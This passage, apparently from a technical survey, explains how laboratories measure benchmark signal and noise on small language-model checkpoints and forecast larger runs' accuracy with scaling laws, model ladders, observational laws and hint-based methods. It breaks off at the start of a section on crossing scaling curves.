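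Averaging reduces noise in any of these scores. The evaluator can ask each question in several wordings and take the mean or the best result, and can also average the scores of the last few checkpoints. If a score fluctuates by 1 point between checkpoints, the mean of five fluctuates by about 0.45 points, or somewhat more if neighbouring checkpoints have correlated errors.

### Four criteria for a useful measurement

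A laboratory has to choose among these options before it knows how the large run will turn out, but it can check whether a measurement behaves sensibly on the small models it already has. Researchers commonly use four criteria for this.

- Monotonicity is the Spearman correlation between the amount of text a model has seen and its score, averaged over models. It is 1 if every model's score rises at every checkpoint.
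- Non-randomness is the best model's final score minus the score of a guesser, divided by the noise. The noise is the standard deviation of the score over a model's last few checkpoints.
- Ranking consistency is the average Kendall's tau between the order of the models at one checkpoint and their order at the next. Early training is usually left out, since the order then changes constantly.
- The signal-to-noise ratio divides the gap between the best and the worst model by the noise, after dividing each by the average score so that the units cancel.

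Suppose four models end at 30%, 32%, 34% and 36% on a test where guessing gives 25%, and each score fluctuates by 1 point. Non-randomness is (36 − 25)/1 = 11, and the signal-to-noise ratio is about 6. If all four had ended between 35.7% and 36%, non-randomness would still be 11, but the signal-to-noise ratio would be only 0.3. Those results would show that the models had learned something, but they wouldn't help anyone choose between them. Monotonicity has the same weakness, because a test can get a perfect value even if every candidate improves equally.

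### The Oslo study

Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), at the University of Oslo, used the first three criteria in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* to compare whole evaluation setups. They left out the signal-to-noise ratio because the ways researchers estimate it did not fit their data. They tested 26 models with 2 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. The models differed only in their training data, which was either web text in the language itself or text machine-translated from English. They used 11 checkpoints per model and 80 tasks.

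The researchers varied eight design choices. Three applied only to multiple-choice questions: the format, the correction for length or common phrases, and the metric. They also varied the number of solved examples in the prompt, the number of wordings, how to put scores from different tasks on one scale, and how to average them. The last choice, for written answers, was whether the model always produces the most likely token or draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

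Two reasonable-looking evaluation setups ranked six Norwegian models in almost opposite orders. Both used five solved examples and the best of several prompt wordings. One used the cloze format, uncorrected log-probabilities and accuracy, while the other used answer letters, length-corrected log-probabilities and answer probability instead of accuracy. They also rescaled and averaged the task scores differently. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was −0.6, so they agreed on only 3 of the 15 pairs of models. The model trained on the web corpus MADLAD-400 came first in one ranking and last in the other, and the models trained on two machine-translated corpora moved from the bottom to the top. Nobody trained larger models on these corpora, so we don't know which ranking was right. But a laboratory could make opposite choices of training data because of settings that many reports mention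 only in an appendix.

To see which settings help, Qian and colleagues compared pairs of setups that differed in a single choice and counted how often each option did better on the three criteria. They then repeated the comparison with checkpoints of three larger multilingual models, Olmo 3 7B, Apertus 8B and Prelude 9B.

| Option | Win rate, 2 billion parameters | Win rate, 7 to 9 billion |
|---|---|---|
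| Answer probability | 93% | 63% |
| Accuracy | 6% | 37% |
| Cloze format | 76% | 61% |
| Lettered format | 20% | 38% |
| Single wording | 37% | 35% |

At 2 billion parameters, answer probability and the cloze format were clearly best. Accuracy and the letter format became much more useful in the larger models, which presumably had learned to handle that format and scored well above chance. On monotonicity alone, accuracy won 9% of its comparisons in the small models and 53% in the larger ones, while answer probability fell from 92% to 44%. PMI was best at separating scores from chance in the small models, where it won 66% of its comparisons on that criterion, but it won only 17% in the larger ones.

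The findings about other choices held at both sizes. Five solved examples worked better than none, several wordings worked better than one, and dividing by length still gave a small advantage. No way of rescaling the task scores was consistently best. When the researchers combined the best option for each choice in the small models, the result ranked sixth among the 264 setups that all four languages shared. A laboratory can therefore tune its choices one at a time and lose little. Qian and colleagues treat the changes with scale as suggestive because they had only three larger models, all of different designs.

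Searching for the best setup takes a lot of compute. Testing the small models took about 11,000 GPU-hours, perhaps half of what training them would take at the speed Ettinger and colleagues reached. A laboratory that has already chosen a setup needs only a fraction of those hours.

A method can also do better on the criteria without adding information. Taking the best score from several wordings improved non-randomness in 80% of comparisons. But the best of several scores is higher than their average even for a model that guesses, and the researchers compared it with the chance level for a single wording. The maximum was already 3.0 points above the mean at the first checkpoint, when the models had learned little, and 5.3 points above it at the end of training, so much of the apparent gain was an artefact. Qian and colleagues also warn that a setup can do well on all three criteria while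 measuring a narrow skill or missing differences in data that matter later.

### Does a clearer signal lead to better choices?

Testing whether such criteria lead to correct decisions requires training the larger models too. Heineman and colleagues used the 25-corpus suite of Magnusson and colleagues for this test. In all, they evaluated 465 models on 30 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated the signal-to-noise ratio of small models, with 60 to 750 million parameters, and how accurately these models predicted the ranking of the corpora at 1 billion parameters (their decision accuracy).

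Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with this decision accuracy at 0.79 and accounted for about 63% of its variation. Neither signal nor noise alone had much relation to it. MMLU and CommonsenseQA, for instance, had nearly the same signal (0.054 and 0.056), but MMLU had less noise (0.004 versus 0.010). MMLU's decision accuracy varied less than CommonsenseQA's when the researchers picked late checkpoints at random.

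A laboratory can estimate a benchmark's noise from the final checkpoints of one training run instead of training the model repeatedly. Heineman and colleagues trained ten models with 1 billion parameters from different random starting values and another ten with the training text in different orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more across these runs also tended to vary more between the last checkpoints of a single run, with R² values of 0.82 and 0.86.

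They then tested three ways of improving the ratio, and switching to bits per byte helped most. The table compares bits per byte with each benchmark's usual score. The ratios are for models with 1 billion parameters, and decision accuracy measures how well models with 150 million parameters predict the order of those larger models.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
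|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| ARC Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| Average of all 30 | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77.0% | 83.7% |

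With exact matching, the small models' ranking on the two mathematics tests predicted the larger models' ranking no better than chance. Using bits per byte instead raised decision accuracy on 90% of all benchmarks, and it helped most on tasks like these, where small models almost never produce a correct answer. But Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy with the same measure at both sizes, so the 90% decision accuracy on Minerva MATH means that small models' bits per byte predict larger models' bits per byte. To predict which large model will solve more problems, a laboratory also needs evidence that bits per byte and exact matching rank large models alike.

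Averaging the scores of the final checkpoints of both the small and the larger models raised decision accuracy for the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3% when the small models had 60 million parameters. Averaging also improved predictions, made partway through training, of how models would rank at the end.

The third method was to drop noisy parts of a test. Using only the 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratio raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. Noisy subjects often contained faulty questions. An earlier audit had found errors in at least 5% of the questions in 20 subjects, and 10 of those were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratio. But a laboratory that keeps only the least noisy subjects may stop measuring some it cares about.

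Adding questions to a benchmark reduces the error from sampling questions, but it doesn't remove the real changes in a model's performance during training. Heineman and colleagues used the program AutoBencher to generate over 30,000 multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia articles. By the formula above, a score of 30% on a test of that size has a standard error of under 0.3 points. Yet scores on this test fluctuated more between checkpoints than scores on 300 questions from ARC Easy, an easier counterpart of ARC Challenge.

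A benchmark is also informative only over a certain range of model sizes. The signal-to-noise ratio of SocialIQA, a test of everyday social reasoning, fell from 8.7 for models with about 1.5 billion parameters to 2.0 at 32 billion. On a set of 500 competition problems, the ratio rose from 0.9 at 1.5 billion parameters to 4.5 at 7 billion. A laboratory that uses the same tests throughout development will therefore rely on some of them at sizes where they provide little information.

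### Better prompts: BOSE

*BOSE*, by Luan, Tian and colleagues (2025) at Ant Group, is one method that combines several of these remedies. For multiple-choice questions, it uses the cloze format instead of answer letters. For open questions, it replaces the long instructions written for chat models with a few solved examples, labeled "Problem" and "Solution". It stops generation when the model begins a new problem, so that the evaluator doesn't mistake the answer to an invented question for the answer to the real one.

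They tested the method on nine benchmarks with 96 checkpoints of their own models, which had 1 and 2 billion parameters. To measure how consistently scores rose during training, they used Kendall's tau between training steps and scores. The method raised average tau from 0.423 to 0.552 for the smaller model and from 0.566 to 0.648 for the larger. Some of the biggest gains came from the cloze format. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the smaller model's tau rose from 0.382 to 0.778. But on Minerva MATH it fell from 0.264 to 0.089, and the larger model's tau fell too. BOSE still marks written answers right or wrong, so a better prompt can't help much when the problems are too hard for the model. Heineman and colleagues got a strong signal from the same problems by measuring bits per byte on a reference solution.

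Luan and colleagues also checked whether base models ranked in the same order as their instruction-tuned versions on the six open-question benchmarks. For six Llama models from Meta, the new prompts raised the average Kendall's tau from 0.412 to 0.778, but most pairs should have been easy to order because the models ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. A harder test used 16 checkpoints of the company's own models, each followed by the same fine-tuning. On this test, tau rose from 0.073 to 0.261, which corresponds to about 63% of pairs in the correct order, up from 54%.

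The comparison somewhat overstates BOSE's advantage, because the original method gave base models instructions without solved examples, although few-shot prompting was already standard. The researchers tested the parts of BOSE separately on several open models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average score was 4.5 with the original prompt, 12.1 with only the added examples, 15.8 with only the simpler wording, and 36.9 with both.

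### Separate suites for small and large models: OlmoBaseEval

Ettinger and colleagues built OlmoBaseEval, a collection of 43 tasks, for developing Olmo 3. Its Easy suite is for experiments on models with less than about 1 billion parameters, and its Main suite is for the final run and mid-training. To find the scales at which each test was informative, they evaluated 25 small models and 70 open models whose training compute ranged from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations. The Main suite was too hard to show any improvement in their largest trial runs, which trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, but the Easy suite gave a signal even at 190 million parameters.

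The Easy suite uses bits per byte for every task. The team had OpenAI's o4-mini write reference programs for 16 programming languages that had no published ones. It also checked that models' rankings on the Easy suite agreed with their rankings on the Main suite. The Main suite scores actual answers, so this check provides some of the evidence that comparing bits per byte with itself does not.

To decide which tasks to average together, the team grouped those that produced similar rankings of the 70 open models, based on 23,000 benchmark results. It then moved a few tasks by hand so that each group had a consistent format. The final groups cover science questions, other multiple-choice questions, short written answers, mathematics, code, and filling gaps in code. A group average is less noisy than a single task's score, and it is useful for decisions such as how much code to include in the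 training data.

The team used signal-to-noise ratios to decide which tests to remove or repair. It replaced samples of 1,000 questions with full test sets where it could. A test in which models predict a program's output was relevant but so noisy that the team reported it separately to avoid distorting the code average. For many mathematics and code tasks, the team sampled up to 32 answers per problem, limited by the goal of finishing each test of a 7-billion-parameter model within 30 minutes on one GPU.

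In some tests with short written answers, the answer keys often lacked acceptable alternatives, so the evaluator marked correct answers wrong. The team turned five such tests into multiple-choice versions, using a language model to write plausible wrong options, after checking 200 sample questions from each test by hand.

A base model can lower its loss on conversations with users just by learning how an assistant usually sounds. To address this, the team used masked perplexity. They compared a 1-billion-parameter base model with a fine-tuned version of it, and masked every token that the fine-tuned version predicted much better. They also masked the user's words. The loss on the remaining tokens should depend less on style and more on what the answers contain.

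Developers who use a benchmark suite to make hundreds of decisions can end up tuning their model to it, so Ettinger and colleagues held out four benchmarks, which they did not run on Olmo 3 until its release. On mathematics in the Main suite, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored 61.9, almost the same as the 62.0 of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, but on the held-out mathematics test it scored 29.6 to Llama's 40.3. The opposite happened with code, where Olmo 3 was slightly behind Google's Gemma 3 27B in the Main suite, 39.7 to 41.6, but ahead on the held-out test, 21.8 to 17.7. The mathematics gap could mean that the team tuned its data too closely to the development tests, or only that the held-out test requires different skills, and one held-out test per ability isn't enough to tell which.

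## How is a larger run's benchmark score forecast?

Before paying for a large run, a laboratory wants to estimate the finished model's benchmark scores. A ranking is enough to choose between candidates, but the laboratory needs an estimated score to decide whether a run is worth its cost. Accuracy is hard to extrapolate because it stays near chance in small models, then rises, then levels off. A laboratory's small runs may cover only the flat beginning of this curve.

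### Two steps, by way of the loss

The usual remedy is to forecast a loss first and then convert it into accuracy. The loss in question is the task loss, meaning the model's bits per byte on the correct answers of one benchmark. Researchers assume that it follows the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, and they fit the five constants separately for each benchmark:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

They then take pairs of task loss and accuracy from the small models and fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

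Acc(L) = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Here b is the accuracy of a very weak model, a + b is the accuracy of a very strong one, and L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between the two. The steepness of the curve is set by k, which is negative because accuracy rises as loss falls.

Suppose the first fit gives L = 0.3/√N + 6/√D + 0.6, with N and D in billions. (All numbers here are invented.) A small model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens has a task loss of 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.50. A target with 9 billion parameters and 3,600 billion tokens should have a loss of 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.80. For a test with four options, the second fit might give a = 0.75, b = 0.25, k = −10 and L₀ = 0.8, so the forecast accuracy is 62.5%. The table shows what happens to this target and a weaker one if the real loss is 0.05 higher than forecast.

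| Forecast loss | Real loss | Forecast accuracy | Real accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.85 | 62.5% | 53.3% |
| 1.20 | 1.25 | 26.3% | 25.8% |

A 6% error in the loss shifts the forecast accuracy by 9 points on the steep part of the curve, but a similar error shifts it by only half a point on the flat part. However, if every small model is on the flat part, with a loss above 1.2, their accuracies all lie between 25% and 26.3%, and a little noise is enough to make the estimates of k and L₀ unreliable.

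Meta used the two-step method for Llama 3 in 2024, first relating training compute to the loss on the correct answers of ARC Challenge, then using a sigmoid to convert that loss to accuracy. The first step relied on compute-optimal models, which divide their training compute between parameters and tokens to reach the lowest loss. Most developers now train on much more text than that, because a smaller model takes less compute to run once trained. Models trained with the same compute can differ in loss depending on how it is divided, so a forecast for such a run has to treat parameters and tokens separately.

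### The model ladder

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia, Liu and colleagues forecast the benchmark scores of two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. They used a "ladder" of 16 small models with the same architecture and data mixture. The team trained models of four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. Training the whole ladder took 5.2 × 10²¹ operations, just under 1% of the compute used for the two target models together.

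For the first step, the researchers used the final losses of the 16 models. For the second, they could use about 1,400 checkpoints, because a partly trained model also has a loss and an accuracy. They smoothed these values and added an artificial point with a loss of 0 and an accuracy of 100%, which kept the curve from degenerating on noisy tests.

| Test | 7B forecast | 7B actual | 13B forecast | 13B actual |
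|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| PIQA | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| SocialIQA | 58.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| ARC Easy | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| ARC Challenge | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 |

The forecasts were off by an average of 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. On four tests they were within about 2 points, but on ARC Challenge they were off by 10 and 11. There, the errors from both steps shifted the forecast in the same direction. For the smaller target, the first step put the loss 7.0% too high, and the second step would have put accuracy 7.6% too low even with the true loss. Together, these errors put the forecast 16.9% below the real score.

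These errors are large compared with the gap between the two target models' scores, which was under 3 points on every test. On OpenBookQA, the method forecast a slightly higher score for the larger model, but that model scored slightly lower than the smaller one. So the method could roughly predict the scores of a run of this kind, but it would be a weak basis for choosing between two similar runs.

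In one variant of their method, Bhagia and colleagues replaced the task loss with ordinary loss on C4, a corpus of web text. This cut the error on ARC Challenge for the smaller target from 16.9% to 1.4% of the true score, but raised the error on MMLU from 1.3% to 2.2%. They kept the task loss because they cared most about MMLU. Averaged over the eight tests, though, the C4 loss did better for both targets, with errors of 3.0% against 5.9% for one target and 5.4% against 6.1% for the other. They could compare the two losses only because the targets had already finished training, so a laboratory that hasn't started its run doesn't know which loss will give the better forecast.

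Noise in the task loss may give some warning that a forecast will be wrong. The researchers measured how much the task loss of their largest ladder model fluctuated over its last ten checkpoints, and compared this with the error of the second step on ten tests. The correlation was 0.82, but most of it comes from WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, which had both the noisiest loss and by far the largest error. Without WinoGrande, the correlation in their figures falls to about 0.33. The main experiment had left out WinoGrande and BoolQ because the ladder models did not improve steadily on them, which can also be checked before the larger run.

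Cutting the ladder's compute from 3.2% to 0.1% of the smaller target model's compute raised the forecast error on MMLU from 1.3% to about 12%. Adding larger models to the ladder improved the forecasts more than training the small ones for longer.

### Accuracy directly from compute

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left out the loss altogether. Their formula has only two constants:

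−ln Q = A/C^α

C is the training compute, and Q is accuracy corrected for guessing: Q = (accuracy − chance)/(1 − chance). The formula applies to models trained with a fixed number of tokens per parameter, here 20. It produces an S-shaped curve without using a sigmoid. For example, a model with Q = 0.20 has −ln Q = 1.61. If α is 0.25, ten times the compute divides 1.61 by 10^0.25, or 1.78, which gives 0.91 and raises Q to 0.40. Two more tenfold increases raise Q to 0.60 and then 0.75, while a tenth of the original compute lowers it to 0.06.

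The Apple researchers trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens. They fitted the formula to runs of 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ operations, leaving out any run that scored less than 5 points above chance. Then they forecast runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute as the largest they had fitted. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2.0 points. The error was 0.7 points on ARC Challenge and 5.6 on GSM8K, which was the largest.

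Krajewski and colleagues compared the methods on their own runs. The direct formula missed by 1.5 points on average, and two versions of the two-step method missed by 4.4 and 4.7. They attribute the two-step method's larger misses to errors accumulating from one step to the next. They also tried a more flexible direct formula, a power law with a bend in it. It fitted the small runs more closely than the simple power law but was less accurate on the large ones, missing by 2.0 points. A close fit to the small runs is therefore weak evidence that a forecast will be good.

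Bhagia and colleagues had come to the opposite view about the middle step. When they merged their two formulas into one, the error for the smaller target grew on half of the tests, and on MMLU it rose from 1.3% to 5.6%. But they fitted the merged formula's seven constants to only 16 models, while Krajewski and colleagues fitted two constants to many more runs. Bhagia and colleagues also forecast further ahead. Their largest ladder model used about 2 × 10²¹ operations, and the OLMo 2 targets used roughly 80 and 200 times as many. An average error of 4 points at that distance may be as good as one of 2 points at 6.7 times. Nobody has yet tested both methods over the same long distance with the same number of small models.

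For runs with other ratios of tokens to parameters, Krajewski and colleagues used −ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β. This resembles the loss formula but omits the constant E, because they assumed that a perfect model could answer every question correctly. Benchmarks with wrong answer keys break this assumption, so the researchers also offer a version with a lower maximum score. On held-out runs, some with 160 tokens per parameter, the average error was 1.8 points.

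The constants, like those in forecasts of loss, hold for only one data mixture. A quarter of the Apple team's training text was code and worked mathematics. When the team trained models on C4 alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance, and the team could fit the formula to only eight tests.

OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's coding ability directly, but across a larger gap in compute. The team extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The average followed a smooth curve, although larger models did worse than smaller ones on some problems.

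### Public models in place of new runs

Most research groups can't afford to train a ladder of models, but developers have released hundreds of models of different sizes. These models were trained with different recipes, so the same compute produces different amounts of ability. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) proposed a way to put them on one curve in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. A family is a set of models that one developer trained in the same way at several sizes, such as Llama 2.

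They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted averages of the scores that vary most across models. The first component was roughly an average of all eight tests and explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three explained about 97%. The researchers interpreted the second as reasoning and the third as programming. The Epoch Capabilities Index is similar but places models on a single scale, whereas this method allows for several abilities.

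The method rests on three relations. If S is a model's short list of abilities, C its compute and B its score on an ordinary benchmark, then

B ≈ γ · S

S ≈ θ log C + ν

σ⁻¹(E) ≈ β · S + α

E is the model's error on the harder task being forecast, and σ⁻¹ turns the S-shaped curve into a straight line. Only θ and ν differ between families, and they describe how efficiently a family turns compute into ability. Ten times the compute added 0.52 to the first component for Llama 2 and 0.13 for OPT, an older family from Meta, so OPT would need ten thousand times the compute to gain the same 0.52.

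Because β and α are the same for all models, weak models from any family can help locate the curve for a hard task. Using only models weaker than Llama 2 7B, Ruan and colleagues forecast performance on tasks where abilities had seemed to appear suddenly. They also used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to forecast how well GPT-4 would do on agent tasks, in which a model acts over many steps. They found that 10 to 20 well-chosen models were enough for most of these results.

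The assumptions can fail if a developer has trained on questions that resemble a benchmark, because the model's score B then rises without a matching rise in the abilities it is supposed to measure. A new data mixture also creates a new family with unknown θ and ν, so the laboratory has to train several models on it to find them. Observational laws help most with the last relation, which predicts performance on a particular hard task from general ability.

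Marin, an open project that trains language models, combined the two approaches. Its Delphi ladder is a series of models trained on one recipe with up to 10²³ operations. According to Marin's model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* (2026), the team published in advance a forecast of the final loss of its largest run, a model with 25 billion parameters. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss and used 300 times less compute than the run. For MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K, Marin added a second step that predicts accuracy from loss. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues explain in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) that Marin fitted this step to other developers' models because its own smaller models all scored at chance.

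Public models can also show what scores post-trained models have reached with a given amount of pre-training compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) fitted a sigmoid in log compute to the 98th percentile of scores from thousands of post-trained models. At 10²⁴ operations, the curve gives 83% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and 54% on a set of hard competition mathematics problems. They fitted the curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, too many newer models scored above the curve because post-training had improved.

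This forecast extends forward in time but not to larger scale, because the researchers tested the boundary only at amounts of compute that the earlier models already covered. The measure is also lenient, since even a flat line that ignored compute missed the intended share by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the sigmoid. Zhang and colleagues still found that the boundary rose consistently with compute, whereas a base model quite often scored lower than one from a different family with less compute.

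### How often is the curve smooth?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that accuracy followed a simple smooth function of loss, y = a·e^(cx) + b, on 18 of them (39%). On some of the other 28, models got worse with scale, or got better and then worse. On others, the scores were very noisy or showed no trend. On the rest, accuracy stayed flat and then suddenly climbed, which the paper calls breakthrough scaling.

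They also found that small changes in the set-up, such as the text used to measure loss, could alter the result. When they measured loss on C4, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama, another public corpus, followed the same curve relating loss to HellaSwag performance. When they measured it on program code, the two curves separated, and the C4 models seemed to do much better at a given loss, probably because RedPajama contains much more code than C4. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which corpus looked better.

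Whether a trend appeared also depended on the benchmark's format and the range of loss the models covered. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell irregularly in the older study, which offered fewer answer choices, but followed a clean curve in Magnusson and colleagues' suite. BoolQ looked trendless in that suite because the models covered only a narrow range of loss, but showed a trend in the older study, where the range was wider.

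The 39% figure does not mean that forecasts fail 61% of the time, because the tally counts breakthroughs against predictability, even though a sigmoid can describe them once some of the models have started to climb. The tally also uses general loss, while the ladder used a loss specific to each task. Lourie and colleagues limit their claim to current practice and note that the two studies they drew on may share biases. Still, the later successes came partly from selection. Bhagia and colleagues dropped two of their ten tests because scores did not rise steadily, and Krajewski and colleagues dropped runs near chance. These precautions are sensible, but they mean the reported errors hold for tests on which small models already show a trend.

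Members of the same group at New York University then tried to forecast the irregular tasks as well. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed formula with a small neural network. It takes the accuracies a training run has reached so far, the amount of further compute, and the probabilities the current model gives to 256,000 tokens of held-out text, and estimates a range for the later accuracy. The team trained it on 144 of Magnusson and colleagues' runs, with models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters.

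On 66 tasks, the network's forecasts were off by 1.99 points on average. A sigmoid fitted to each task was off by 3.56 points, even though the researchers had given it the true future loss. The sigmoids did worst on models from other families, where their errors were about four times as large as on repeats of the training runs. This supports the earlier warning that such a curve applies to only one set-up. The experiment also suggests that averaging the loss discards useful information. On HellaSwag, the full version of the network was off by 0.5 points, compared with 0.9 for a version given only past accuracies and 1.8 for one also given average token probabilities.

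However, the network needs the first 20% of a run to forecast the rest, so it could help a laboratory decide whether to continue a run but not whether to start one.

Another approach is to avoid converting loss into accuracy wherever possible. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) build on evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities at the same loss, even if they differ in size, architecture or settings. If so, a laboratory can choose between two architectures without knowing what score a loss corresponds to, because the architecture that reaches each loss with less compute also reaches each score with less compute.

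Even forecasting loss can require a very thorough search for good hyperparameters. Many researchers had concluded that scaling laws are unreliable below about 100 million parameters, but Lourie, Cho and colleagues found them in models of 4 to 34 million after such a search. They saw no law with 4 settings per model size, one that extrapolated poorly with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. Small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The search is still practical because one run at 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as about 65,000 runs at 4 million.

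They also showed how quickly a well-fitted law becomes unreliable beyond the sizes it was fitted to. They drew several independent samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes and fitted a law to each sample. The curves agreed closely near the data and then spread apart, mainly because the estimates of E, the loss that remains at unlimited scale, varied widely. The estimate of E can also change which design looks better. In a test of two positions for the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range, one position was better at every size they trained. When they fitted a separate E for each position, the extrapolated curves eventually crossed and the other position was predicted to win, but the curves did not cross when both shared one E.

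None of this helps with choosing training data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues conclude that small experiments on data choice have limited power to predict large-scale results. Measuring loss on many kinds of text might help. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) describes formulas that convert a set of losses into accuracy, with low error on 14 benchmarks. An accurate fit required more than 200 separate validation sets.

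### Abilities that small models do not yet show

If every small model scores at chance, there is no trend to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* by fine-tuning the small models on the task. They found that a fine-tuned model rises above chance at a higher pre-training loss than one that has not been fine-tuned, so a weaker model is enough to show the ability. Fine-tuning on more examples moved this threshold further.

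One method models accuracy as A·max(T − L, 0) + B, where L is the pre-training loss, B is the score from guessing, and T is the loss below which accuracy starts to improve. T depends on the number n of fine-tuning examples: T(n) = k(log n)^α + c. Researchers fit the constants to many fine-tuned models. Setting n to the small number of solved examples in an ordinary prompt then gives the loss at which a model should start to succeed without fine-tuning.

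To test this, they fitted the formula to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model in OpenLLaMA, a family of open models, and checked it against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four tests, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then left out later checkpoints to measure how far ahead the method could forecast. On MMLU, a model that had just crossed the threshold had used 4.3 times as much compute as the best model needed for the forecast. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K, 1.9 on CommonsenseQA, and 2.3 on CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical. Three of the small checkpoints had just passed the threshold on GSM8K, although they still scored below 3%.

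Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that nobody could check. All the Llama 2 models failed almost completely at APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The method predicted a threshold about 0.15 below the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model. They estimated that reaching it would take a model of about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. This conversion also suggests that the success criterion was generous, because if a 0.15 difference in loss corresponds to a model more than four times as large, a permitted error of 0.1 can mean that the predicted size is off by a factor of two or more.

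Van Adrichem and colleagues published a longer-range method in November 2026 that leaves the small models unchanged and makes the test easier by giving hints. One kind of hint shows the first part of a worked solution, another shows the whole solution with some words hidden, and a third lets a stronger "teacher" model influence each token the small model writes. For each kind, a number H sets the amount of help, and H = 0 is the original test.

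The researchers found that accuracy rises smoothly with H even in models that score almost nothing without help, and that more help acts much like more compute. They therefore fitted one formula to all sizes and all levels of help:

accuracy = max(F, l + (u − l) · σ(β₁ log₁₀ C + β₂H + β₃))

F is a floor for models that cannot do the task, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the curve, and σ is the sigmoid function. If β₁ were 1 and β₂ were 4, for instance, a small model's score with a hint of H = 0.5 would indicate how a model with 100 times the compute would score without a hint. To make the forecast, the researchers enter the large run's compute and set H to 0.

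The main test used Marin's Delphi ladder and GSM8K. Models trained with fewer than 10²² operations scored between 0.5% and 2%, and the largest, trained with 10²³, scored 25.9%. Using a teacher that was given the solution, the researchers forecast that score to within 3 points from models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth of the largest model's compute. An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² operations only reduced the error to 12 points.

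The team repeated most of the small runs from different random starting values and averaged the results, which reduced the forecast error. Across nine choices of which models to fit, the mean error was 3.3 points with the averaged results and 10.2 with only the original run at each size.

The two kinds of hint that need no teacher are easier to use, and the researchers also tried them on four families of post-trained models with hard mathematics and expert-level questions. The median error over all families and tests was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the ordinary sigmoid. This comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the main results cover only cases in which some models in a family scored zero and others did not. Such cases give an ordinary sigmoid very little information, and in one case it forecast almost 100% for a model that scored 12%. The large models also already existed,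 so the researchers could see the right answers while they developed the method.

Only Delphi was a true ladder with a single recipe, and van Adrichem and colleagues say the shortage of such ladders is their main limitation. The method also requires a correct worked solution for every problem, which will be increasingly hard to obtain for abilities beyond those of current models.

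## Can small runs pick the best of several candidates?

The simplest way to choose between data mixtures is to train one small model on each and pick the mixture whose model scores best. The small models only need to rank the mixtures correctly, not predict the larger models' scores, so this works as long as the mixtures' scaling curves don't cross as the models grow.

### Crossing curves

Here are invented scaling laws for two mixtures, where C is the training compute as a multiple of the proxy run's:

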